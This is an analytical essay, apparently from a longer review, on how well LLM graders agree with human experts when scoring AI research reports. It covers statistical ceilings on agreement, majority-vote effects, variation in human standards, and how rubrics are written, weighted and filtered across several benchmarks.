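Some studies use "upper bound" for the lower of these two figures. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) correlated individual people's answers with the group's combined answer to estimate the most a model could achieve, and noted that models may exceed the estimate. Exceeding it shows only that a grader agrees with the combined answer more closely than a typical individual does.

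The ceiling is lower if the grader's scores vary from run to run. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the two reliabilities before taking the square root. A grader reliability of 0.90 lowers the ceiling from 0.89 to √(0.79 × 0.90) = 0.84.

The ceiling also depends on which reports the experts read. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points in the example above, which makes E about 79. If the same three experts judged reports whose quality varied by only 5 points, R₁ would fall to 0.24 and the ceiling to 0.70. A ceiling estimated from reports of widely varying quality is therefore too high for comparing reports of similar quality.

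*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) extends the calculation to cases where experts disagree more about some items than others, and recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. It also uses the ceiling to interpret the results of a model that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. On one kind of distortion, the model's correlation with human ratings was only 0.39. The ratings there were less reliable than usual, but the ceiling was still 0.70, so disagreement among the raters explains only part of the poor result.

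### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with each other

Several validation studies report that a grader agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. In DeepResearch Bench, the grader agreed with experts 71.3% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. A grader can get this result even if it is no better than an expert, or somewhat worse.

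Suppose each expert picks the better of two reports 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A majority of three experts is right more often than any one of them. All three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, which makes 89.6%. A grader that is right 80% of the time, exactly like one expert, agrees with this majority

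0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%

of the time. That is nearly six points above the experts' 68%, although the grader is no better than they are.

| How often the grader is right | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 64% | 68% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

A grader that is right only 73% of the time would agree with the majority of experts 68% of the time, which is as often as two experts agree with each other, but it would agree with a single expert only 64% of the time.

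Averaging experts' ratings produces the same effect. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters and two language models judged AI replies to people in distress. On whether a reply endorsed the person's view of events, the two raters had a kappa of 0.40 with each other, while the models had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the raters' average. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the raters. On how soothing a reply was, the raters agreed well with each other (0.80), and both models did worse.

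Real studies differ from the 80% example in ways that can shrink or reverse the effect. Most importantly, experts' mistakes aren't independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had people and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. The texts that divided trained human coders also divided the models and the crowdworkers.

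Suppose that half the pairs of reports are so easy that every expert is right, and that each expert is right 60% of the time on the other half. Each expert's overall accuracy is still 80%. Two experts now agree on 76.0% of pairs, and an equally accurate grader agrees with the majority of three experts on 76.5%. The advantage of using a majority falls from nearly six points to half a point, because a majority vote doesn't improve accuracy on easy pairs and improves it only a little on very hard ones.

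Experts and graders may also make the same mistakes. If a confident style misleads both, they will agree on the wrong report, and the agreement rate will overstate how often the grader is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes the general point that accuracy against the unobserved truth differs from agreement with combined human labels, and that many benchmarks have treated the two as the same.

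The choice of systems can even decide who appears to win. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their figures for different subsets of the six systems:

| Systems compared | Experts' agreement with each other | Grader's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The highest- and lowest-ranked | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The two highest-ranked | 55.3% | 43.4% |

A developer who tested only the first pair could report that the grader beats the experts by more than ten points, even though it trails them by twelve on the two best systems.

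*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the better cases for a grader that outperforms individual experts. An automated pipeline took research ideas, ran experiments and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 graded by choosing the better of two. To check these choices, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, and five of them judged each of ten pairs. The grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

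The comparison of 68% with 58% is fair, since both figures measure agreement with individual experts. The experts' agreement with each other implies that a grader that always sided with the majority would have scored between 72% and 78%, so 68% is a good result. But the study had only ten pairs, and the grader's 95% interval, 54% to 80%, includes the experts' 58%. The grader's eight matches out of ten with the majority are also weaker evidence than they look. If each expert is independently right 70% of the time, two experts agree on 58% of pairs, which is the observed rate. A grader no better than one expert would then match the majority of five on at least eight pairs about 23% of the time. A study of this size can't establish Artiles and colleagues' claim that the grader follows the consensus more closely than a typical expert, though the claim may well be true.

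### The same grader against different people

Human ratings can be reliable without measuring the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The summaries came from SummEval, an established collection of outputs from 16 summarization systems on 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

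| Criterion | Grader and experts | Grader and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The grader looks either moderately good or useless, depending on whose ratings it is compared with. As Narayanan moved from the smallest to the largest version of the grader, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

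The crowdworkers' ratings were too consistent to have come from random clicking. One crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. On coherence, the crowd panel's reliability was 0.83 and the expert panel's was 0.79, which give ceilings of 0.91 and 0.89. The R₁ of 0.559 in the worked example is Narayanan's estimate for one of these experts on coherence. Calculating the ceiling for either panel would not have revealed a problem, because reliability measures only whether the raters in a panel agree with each other.

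The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article instead, so they were not useful for comparing systems.

Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, which probably made them agree more, so expertise may not be the only cause of the gap.

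Experts and a grader can also disagree over what a criterion means. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two newer models on the same summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for three of the criteria, but below zero for both models on fluency. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the collection is in lower case. The models may have penalised the lower case while the experts ignored it. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one side gives consistently lower scores, so this result is compatible with Narayanan's 0.43 for fluency.

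In medicine, the way researchers combine experts' verdicts has had a similarly large effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one study in which agreement between grader and experts fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when the human standard changed. In the thirteen studies with a rate of agreement, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in thirteen. Agreement tended to be higher on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics, such as checking facts in hospital records, than on open-ended ones such as counselling.

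In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), four medical experts and GPT-4 each compared 246 pairs of summaries and chose the better one or called a tie.

| Human standard | GPT-4's agreement |
|---|---|
| At least one of the four experts | 83% |
| The experts' majority decision | 51% |
| Each expert separately | 37% to 51% |

All four experts agreed on only 19% of pairs. On the rest, they gave at least two of the three possible verdicts, so a grader that guessed at random would match at least one expert on at least 60% of all pairs. It would match the majority decision on 33%. The 83% in the abstract counts a match with any of the experts, which becomes easier the more they disagree.

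Chen and colleagues also asked two people without medical training to reach joint verdicts on the simpler tasks. GPT-4 agreed with them 64% of the time and with the experts' majority 51% of the time, while the two human groups agreed only 38% of the time. This resembles Hwang and colleagues' finding about near-experts, although GPT-4 is now an old model and the difference may be smaller for newer ones. In Chi and colleagues' study, by contrast, newer models agreed more with trained raters than with lay people, and a majority of lay raters noticed only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked.

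### Noise or a real difference

Disagreement among experts can be treated as noise or as information. The first view assumes that an expert who was tired, skimmed a section or missed an error would have given a different verdict the next day. Averaging the verdicts of more experts then brings the panel closer to the report's true quality and raises the ceiling on agreement. On the second view, experts disagree because competent readers need different things from a report.

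The derivation of the ceiling can't separate the two. Cumlin counts a rater's personal taste and standards as noise, along with how recently the rater had eaten. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict the average rating, but the average may match no individual rater's view. Suppose a company's lawyers give a narrow, well-sourced report 9 out of 10 and a broad, thinly sourced one 5, while its strategists give the opposite scores, so that both reports average 7. A grader that gave both a 7 would match the panel's average perfectly but be wrong for every reader. Adding more lawyers and strategists to the panel wouldn't fix this.

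Hwang and colleagues favour the second interpretation, concluding that the experts had different notions of a good answer. They compared each expert's preferences with the same expert's ratings of separate qualities. One expert's choices followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Their conclusion is plausible, but each expert's pattern comes from at most 30 pairs of reports, so some of the variation could easily be chance. A direct test would have the same experts judge the same reports again some weeks later. If they contradicted themselves much less often than they contradicted one another, their disagreements would reflect real differences rather than noise.

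Some disagreement also comes from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear set of coding rules, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. They argue that when a capable model and a careful person disagree, researchers shouldn't assume the person is right. Their evidence comes from yes-or-no classification of political texts, where clearer rules can settle many cases. Clearer rules would help less when graders choose which of two long reports they prefer overall, because the rules would have to specify how much weight to give a citation compared with broader coverage. The lawyers and the strategists would want different rules for that.

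If the differences are real, a validation study needs experts who resemble the people who will use the reports. Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts for a grader meant to represent general users. For judgments that require deep knowledge, they recommend people who write their own questions. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of reader would also help. A grader with a pooled agreement of 70% could match all readers 70% of the time, or it could match half of them 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

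## Rubrics: who writes them and whether graders apply them as experts do

Grading with a rubric can fail because the grader applies a criterion differently from an expert, or because the criteria leave out something experts care about. Measuring how often the grader and experts agree on each criterion can reveal only the first problem.

Suppose a hospital asks a research agent whether to buy a second MRI scanner to shorten its waiting list. An expert and an automated grader each mark the agent's report on four criteria.

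| Criterion | Expert | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| The report states the current waiting time | met | met |
| The report compares the prices of at least two scanners | met | met |
| The report estimates how many extra scans a second scanner could perform | met | met |
| The report makes a clear recommendation | met | met |

They agree on every verdict, and the report scores 100%. But the report mentions in passing that the present scanner stands idle two days a week because the hospital can't recruit enough radiographers, and it recommends a second scanner anyway. The expert would agree with every verdict in the table and still reject the report, since the new scanner would stand idle too. A fifth criterion about staffing would have caught the mistake, but its author would have needed to know that staff shortages often limit scanning.

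### Applying the criteria

Sharma and colleagues tested how graders apply criteria that people had written. For each of the 101 tasks in ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the question and criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final adjustments. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they had a strong scientific or technical background and were good at designing tasks, not that they specialized in each topic. They worked only on subjects they knew. Three research agents each wrote a report for every task, and nine annotators judged the 303 reports against the criteria.

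For DRBench Pro, ten annotators with PhD-level training produced 3,695 verdicts on 12 reports. Two people labelled each item separately, agreeing with a kappa of 0.84, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives each grader's macro-F1 against the human labels. The ranges for ResearchRubrics cover the three agents.

| Benchmark and grader | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
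| ResearchRubrics, GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| ResearchRubrics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| ResearchRubrics, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| DRBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DRBench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| DRBench Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on DRBench Pro than on ResearchRubrics, so the gap probably comes from the criteria and the human labels. A DRBench Pro criterion requires the report to cover a specific link between two Wikipedia topics. For example, one criterion in a task on the history of roguelike computer games concerns the link between characters' permanent death and players' habit of copying saved games to undo it. A reader can usually tell whether a report covers such a link. ResearchRubrics also has criteria for points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking,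 and for how well a report brings together evidence from several sources. The criteria on references and on synthesis had a slightly higher rate of disagreement than the rest. Sharma and colleagues put their graders at least 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement.

The 0.893 is good evidence that the grader reads carefully, but weaker evidence that it judges like an expert. Huang and colleagues told their annotators not to fill gaps in the report from their own knowledge, so a careful reader with no special training might have given much the same verdicts. The verdicts also come from only 12 reports. The developers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro because it did best of the three graders on these same verdicts, which biases the figure slightly upward.

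Both teams recorded three verdicts and then merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied". Agreement rose for every grader, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. Part of the rise comes from merging itself, which removes any disagreement between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" and can't create new ones. Random guessing among equally common verdicts would also give a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two verdicts but only 0.33 with three. But the large jump for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests a real problem with partial credit, since its verdicts mostly matched people's on which criteria a report fully satisfied but not on which it partially satisfied.

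The wording of a criterion also matters. When Sharma and colleagues added a few short examples to each criterion, macro-F1 with two verdicts rose by one to three points. When they had a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, it fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing. The longer versions probably no longer meant quite the same thing. A developer who lets a model rewrite an expert's rubric may therefore lose much of what the expert contributed.

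### Choosing the criteria

Researchers can test whether a rubric captures quality by comparing its scores with experts' overall judgments of the same reports. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this while adding parts of the rubric one at a time. Domain experts adapted its 50 tasks from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. All tasks share the same 101 detailed rubric items, each scored from 1 to 10. For each task, an expert also wrote guidance listing what an adequate report should contain. For example, the guidance for a task on value iteration, a method for solving decision problems step by step, requires, among other things, a proof that the method converges and an example where it fails to converge at the usual rate.

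The human study used 15 tasks with three reports each. Two experts in the relevant field gave every report an overall score from 1 to 5, spending an average of an hour and a half per report. Five language models then graded the reports under four sets of instructions. The first three columns compare the models' scores with the average of the two experts' scores, and the last shows how well the models agreed with one another.

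| Instructions to the grader | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the same order | Krippendorff's alpha among graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score overall quality | 0.63 | 0.59 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Score five dimensions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Add the detailed criteria | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Add the experts' guidance | 0.73 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.74 | 79% | |

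Splitting quality into dimensions helped the graders order pairs of reports. Adding detailed criteria brought no further improvement, and the two correlations fell slightly. The experts' guidance gave the largest gain in correlation and also made the five models more consistent with one another. In a separate test, Han and colleagues removed the detailed criteria but kept the guidance, and all three measures of agreement with the experts fell, so the criteria were still useful.

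These differences rest on very little data. The correlations are calculated within each task, so each one compares just three reports. With no ties, a Spearman correlation over three reports can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping one neighbouring pair in the correct order lowers it from 1 to 0.5. A typical grader would go from 0.59 to 0.71 by correcting one such swap in three or four of the 15 tasks. The rise from 76% to 84% amounts to fewer than four more correct pairs out of 45. Using five graders doesn't help much because they all read the same reports, and a different 15 tasks could plausibly have shown no gain.

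It is also unclear why the guidance helped, if it did. Unlike the 101 shared items, it is specific to the task and was written by an expert. A model can also write task-specific guidance, but the study doesn't compare model-written guidance with the expert's. In the hospital example, the missing criterion about staffing was specific to the question, and a model might have thought of it.

### Checking claims separately

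A report can get a high rubric score even if many of its facts are wrong. DEER therefore uses a separate program to extract a report's claims and check them against the sources the report cites. The program checks each sentence against its own citations and those of any earlier sentences its meaning depends on, so it can also check claims that have no citation of their own. For example, if one sentence cites a source for the efficiency of a solar cell and the next explains the cause without a citation, the program checks the explanation against the same source. Only 62.5% of the checkable claims in the evaluated reports had their own citation, and this method raised the share that the program could check to about 91%.

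The program's verdicts are less reliable than this coverage suggests. In a test sample, human annotators had marked 82 claims as supported and five as unsupported. The version that Han and colleagues adopted was right 77.0% of the time, which corresponds to 67 of the 87 claims. Calling every claim supported would have been right 94% of the time. With 20 errors and only five unsupported claims, the program must have rejected at least 15 claims that the annotators considered supported. It was right 88.5% of the time on a second set, for which the team had falsified claims by reversing their meaning or changing a number.

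Even a perfect check of this kind would show only that sources support the claims, not that the claims are true. DEER's "claim factuality" is the share of checkable claims that their sources support, so a claim that accurately repeats an error in its source passes. The comparison with experts covered only the rubric scores, not the claim checks or the final score that combines them.

### The same verdicts, combined differently

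DRBench Pro tests more cleanly how much the choice of criteria matters, because Huang and colleagues kept the grader's verdicts fixed and changed only the way of combining them. Six agents each wrote one report for each of 12 tasks, and three experts rated each of the 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, without knowing which agent had written it.

The criteria for each task form a tree. Ten main directions of research branch into subtopics, which branch into details. A simple count of satisfied criteria gives most of the weight to the details, because there are so many of them. Huang and colleagues' breadth score works upward from the details instead. At every point above the lowest level, the score is

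B = 0.6x + 0.4M

where x is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion at that point and 0 otherwise, and M is the average score of the branches directly below. For a typical tree, this changes the weights a great deal.

| Level | Criteria per task | Share of a simple count | Share of the breadth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main directions | 10 | 3% | 60% |
| Subtopics | 50 | 16% | 24% |
| Details | 246 | 80% | 16% |

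The depth score gives most weight to the branches a report covers best and reduces the credit for details if the report skips the link leading to them. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth.

The simple count had an average Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. Giving the three levels equal weight raised the correlation to 0.72, and the overall score correlated at 0.83. The macro-F1 of 0.893 applies equally to all three methods, so this difference couldn't have been found by studying the verdicts alone.

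The result is stronger than DEER's in some ways. Each task has six reports instead of three, and the six agents' average scores on the full benchmark were close, between 44.8% and 47.8%, so one obviously bad agent can't explain the agreement. But 12 tasks is a small sample. The experts also rated breadth and depth alongside overall quality, which may have led them to think of quality mostly as coverage. If they did, the study is weaker evidence about whether DRBench Pro would detect the error in a report like the hospital's, which covered the topic but drew the wrong conclusion.

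### Rubrics from experts and from models

The main argument for letting models write rubrics is cost. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce 2,593 criteria, over an hour each. DRBench Pro's 144 tasks and 44,102 criteria cost about $1,611 in Claude Opus 4.8 fees, less than four cents per criterion. Experts' rubrics also go out of date. A new company filing can change the correct answer to a financial question, and someone then has to revise the rubric.

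Cheap rubrics may be poor, however, and those written by models vary a lot. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of generating rubrics for financial research. In the paper's own system, experts write general guidance once, for example on which evidence to accept and how to divide the points. One language model then researches the correct values for each question, a model from another company reopens the sources and recalculates the values, and software enforces the rules on points.

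BigFinanceBench is a set of financial research questions with expert rubrics. The simplest method, asking a model for a rubric in a single prompt, reproduced 33% of the experts' criteria with the same expected value, while Lee and colleagues' system reproduced 61%. Another generator, Qworld, covered 92% of what the experts' criteria required but gave the same value for only 24% of them. Like the cost criterion in the bicycle example, a criterion without the expected value can reward a wrong figure.

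The choice of rubric strongly affected scores. The same three graders scored eight AI answers to each BigFinanceBench question using both the experts' rubric and Lee and colleagues' rubric. The two rubrics put most pairs of answers in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.62), but scores for the same answer differed between rubrics by 19 points on average. Since the graders were the same, this difference comes from the criteria and their weights.

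Experts make mistakes, so a large difference from their scores doesn't prove that the generated rubric is worse. Lee and colleagues therefore showed three in-house analysts both rubrics for each of 45 questions from three benchmarks, without telling them which was which, and had them choose the one they would rather grade with.

| Analyst | Preferred the generated rubric | Tie | Preferred the expert rubric |
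|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 34 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 34 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 107 | 7 | 21 |

The analysts often objected that the experts' rubrics gave points for facts nobody had asked for, or gave every step the same weight. In one case, an answer that stopped halfway would still have earned half the points. Three of the 45 expert rubrics also contained factual errors. One, for a question about Intel, listed revenue as falling in two divisions where it had grown. Lee and colleagues didn't check the values that the analysts questioned in the generated rubrics, so it is unknown whether those rubrics had fewer errors.

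The analysts' preference is clear, but it is limited as evidence. They could tell the two styles apart because the generated rubrics divided 100 points into fractions, while the expert ones used whole numbers. They weren't told which style was the experts', though some may have guessed. As in-house analysts, they may also share the developers' idea of a good rubric. Most importantly, they judged the rubrics without using them to grade answers, and a rubric can look sensible but still produce scores that experts would dispute. In a separate test against human graders' scores, the generated rubrics put 22 of 26 pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 20 for the next best method, a difference too small to mean much.

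The analysts also disagreed about what a rubric should reward. Analyst A objected when a rubric gave much weight to inputs and intermediate steps. Analyst C preferred credit for each step because it shows where a calculation went wrong and lets an answer with one error keep some points. Analyst A chose the expert rubric only on one benchmark, and Analyst C only on another. This looks more like the disagreement between lawyers and strategists than like noise, and no single rubric would satisfy both analysts.

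When a model writes the criteria, the choice of model may also affect the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 built DRBench Pro, and a newer Claude model came first on it. When Huang and colleagues had another company's model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead of Grok 4.5, but its lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude Opus 5's score on those tasks fell from 57% to 40%. Ten tasks are too few to establish that Claude's criteria favour Claude, but the drop shows that percentages from different rubrics can't be compared.

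### Keeping only what graders agree on

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, went further and took experts out of writing and selecting criteria. They collected 104 questions from users of a financial research service and had ten products write a report on each. Language models then read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three models from different companies applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question. Luan and colleagues kept the 3,687 criteria on which the three models agreed for every report. They then dropped any criterion that all ten reports met or all ten failed, leaving 2,600, or 18% of the original criteria.

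To justify replacing experts with models, they had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judge 4,052 criterion-report pairs. The abstract reports 98.67% agreement between people and models, but this covers only the pairs on which the three analysts were unanimous and the three models were too. Across all pairs, the analysts' majority verdict matched the models' 90.4% of the time (kappa 0.81). This is still good agreement and supports using these models to apply yes-or-no criteria, but it doesn't show that an analyst would have chosen the criteria that remained.

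Selecting for consistency could easily remove the criteria that need the most judgment. "The report states the current waiting time" would pass the first filter, but the models might disagree about "The recommendation takes account of the staff shortage" on one report out of ten, which would be enough to remove it. Luan and colleagues' data suggest that this could matter. When they ran the same model three times, 6.9% of its verdicts on following instructions changed at least once, compared with 10.0% of its verdicts on insight. A criterion passes only if the models agree on all ten reports. If the three models disagreed at those rates, independently from one report to the next, 49% of the criteria on instructions would pass, but only 35% of those on insight. Luan and colleagues don't report how many criteria of each type passed, so the real effect is unknown.

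The second filter has a smaller effect. It removed 1,087 criteria, 1,056 of which every report satisfied. Removing them widened the gap between the best and worst products from 26 to 36 points without changing the products' order. Choosing the criteria using only seven of the ten products gave nearly the same ranking of all ten, so the filter doesn't seem to be tailored to particular products. But because the criteria come from the reports, the method will tend to miss anything that all ten reports left out. Even if models wrote a criterion for such an omission, every report would fail it and the second filter would remove it.

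Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" criteria, though reproducible and informative, have not been proven correct. That may be enough for ranking products cheaply. Judging whether a report is good requires criteria that someone who knows the field has chosen or at least checked for omissions. This matters even more if developers also use the rubric as a training reward. FinAutoRubric's compromise, in which experts set the general rules and models fill in the details, seems more promising than removing experts altogether. Other developers take their criteria from analysts' existing reports.

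### Weights, penalties and partial credit

Weights can change which system ranks first even if everyone accepts every verdict. DEER's overall score is the unweighted average of seven dimensions, two of which concern the use of outside information. GPT-5.2 without web access scored higher than OpenAI's research agent on each of the other five.

| System | Average of five quality dimensions | Average of two information dimensions | Overall |
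|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without web access | 6.99 | 3.14 | 5.89 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 6.33 | 6.93 | 6.50 |

The research agent wins overall because the two information dimensions make up 29% of the score. If they made up less than about 15%, the order would reverse. A client who has to defend every figure to a regulator would want them to count for more than 29%, while someone who wants a well-argued first draft might not.

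A weighted sum also lets a report offset a fatal flaw by meeting many minor criteria. In ResearchRubrics, criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and a response that fails one is considered fundamentally flawed. But the scoring formula doesn't enforce this. If a rubric has one criterion worth 5 points and ten worth 1 point each, a report that fails only the mandatory criterion scores 67%, while one that meets only the mandatory criterion scores 33%. FinAutoRubric reduces the problem by requiring that more than half the points go to what the question asked for. A benchmark could also fail any report that misses a mandatory criterion, regardless of its other points.

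Partial credit can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose agent A fully satisfies 60 of 100 equally weighted criteria and fails the rest, while agent B fully satisfies 50 and partially satisfies 30. B leads by 65% to 60% if partial satisfaction earns half credit, but A leads by 60% to 50% if it earns none. In ResearchRubrics, removing partial credit lowered every agent's score by six to eight points but left the order unchanged, with Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third. Because the comparison covers only three agents, it is weak evidence that partial credit rarely changes rankings.

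Removing partial credit makes grading stricter about merits but more lenient about faults. When Sharma and colleagues allow only two verdicts, they count "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". A report that partially satisfies a criterion for a merit then loses the half credit, while one that partially satisfies a criterion for a fault with a weight of −4 avoids a 2-point penalty.

Penalties can outweigh large differences in coverage. A report that earns 8 out of 10 points but has a fault with a 5-point penalty scores 30%, below a faultless report that earns only 5 points. That ranking is right if the fault is real and serious, but if the fault isn't there, the grader's mistake lowers the better report's score by 50 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues don't test how much the penalties affect their ranking. The low kappa in RubricAtlas suggests that graders are weak at applying penalties.

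## Analysts' reports as the source of the answer key

Having experts write a rubric for every task is slow, but many experts have already published reports on similar questions. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from such reports, turning 132 articles by human experts into 132 tasks with 9,430 criteria. Most of the team had also built the first DeepResearch Bench, which scores reports against reference reports from Google's agent.

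### From a published article to a rubric

Li and colleagues began with the tasks in the first benchmark and searched for open-access articles on similar questions. They kept articles that drew conclusions from evidence in many public sources, and excluded any whose findings depended on laboratory experiments or complex data mining. Most of the 132 articles are academic reviews, on subjects ranging from solid-state batteries to the psychology of conspiracy theories. A few come from organisations such as the OECD, and hardly any resemble reports analysts write for clients.

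A language model then read each article, or part of it, and wrote a task that the article would answer. Its instructions were to write 50 to 200 criteria per task, each containing the answer. For example, a criterion should require a report to blame small cities' loss of workers on a mismatch in the types of jobs available, rather than just to give reasons for the loss. A grader with no knowledge of the subject can then recognise a wrong answer.

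Next, an automated grader applied the criteria to the article they came from. If the article met less than 90% of the criteria on facts, or of those on analysis, the model had probably invented some of them and had to start again. Annotators then cut redundant or illogical criteria and clarified vague ones. Finally, experts in each field checked that the criteria matched the article, mattered for the task and relied only on public information. The experts spent over 400 hours on these checks, or about two and a half minutes per criterion, compared with more than an hour in ResearchRubrics.

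The average task has 53 criteria on facts, 13 on analysis and 6 on presentation. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each criterion as met or not met, and a report's score is the share it meets. Since all criteria count equally, facts make up about three quarters of the score. OpenAI's agent came first with 45.4%, just ahead of Google's agent on Gemini 3 Pro with 44.6%. If facts, analysis and presentation had counted equally, Google's agent would have led by 60.0% to 59.7%.

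The human validation covers only ten AI-written reports. Annotators marked each report against its criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 91.8% of the time (F1 score 0.90). GPT-5 agreed 88.4% of the time (F1 0.78). At about 71 criteria per task, ten reports give roughly 700 verdicts, which is enough to show that Gemini usually applies the criteria as people do. But the annotators never judged how good the reports were, so the study can't show whether a higher score means a better report, which the DEER and DRBench Pro studies tried to test.

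The benchmark has since changed its grader to GPT-5.5. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reproduces the official scores from September 2026. The five agents on both lists scored two to five points lower than before, but their ranking did not change. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new grading ignored images and left out reports that existed only as PDFs.

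### Does covering an expert's points show expert quality?

The case for this method is roughly that experts wrote the article, so it contains what a good answer needs, and a report that covers the same points therefore has the quality of an expert's work.

The first step, choosing the source articles, is the safest. Li and colleagues chose articles that had usually taken their authors weeks or months to produce and had passed through reviewers and editors. But peer review supports an article only as an answer to its own question, and a model wrote the benchmark's question afterward.

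The second step is weaker, because an article also reflects its authors' purpose, tastes and available space. In the instructions to the model, an example task about Peter van Mensch, a museum scholar, asks for a complete list of his major works, among other things. More than half of the factual criteria each name one publication, and the list stops in 2004 with the note that it "ends here as in the original". The criteria therefore count a work as major if it appears in the source's bibliography.

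Another example in the instructions, on circuits that read computer memory, avoids this problem by naming all 13 designs to compare and every column of the required table. This makes it fair to grade an agent on coverage, but the agent no longer has to decide what to cover, which is a large part of an analyst's job. As a task reveals more about its source article, its criteria become fairer but test less of the agent's judgment about what matters.

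Li and colleagues interpret scores below 50% as a substantial gap between agents and human experts. The source articles met at least 90% of the criteria on facts and analysis in the automatic check because the criteria came from those articles. No second expert attempted the tasks, so there is no human score to compare with. Some agents now score above 50%. The LongCat team's own agent scored 51.4%, and the highest score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses 130 tasks, is 56.1%.

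### What one report leaves out

Wang and colleagues built RubricAtlas so that no single report would set the standard. They sorted its 3,079 Chinese financial reports, all from January to September 2026, into 99 types, with a median of 30 reports each. One type covers the operations and valuation of oil and gas producers. A language model extracted the questions each report addresses, merged those that different reports share, and generally dropped any that appeared in fewer than three reports. The model then divided each of the remaining 921 questions into required results, and each result into yes-or-no checks, for a total of 8,160 checks.

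The checks specify what to analyse, not what to conclude. One question for oil and gas producers asks which verifiable capabilities give a company an advantage over comparable firms, and whether that advantage can last. It appears in 14 of the 21 reports of this type, each about a different company. A full answer needs three results:

- capabilities backed by figures that a reader can check
- a like-for-like comparison with named competitors
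- conditions that could sustain or erode the advantage

There are nine checks. A penalty rule sets the second result to zero if the report compares the company only with an industry average.

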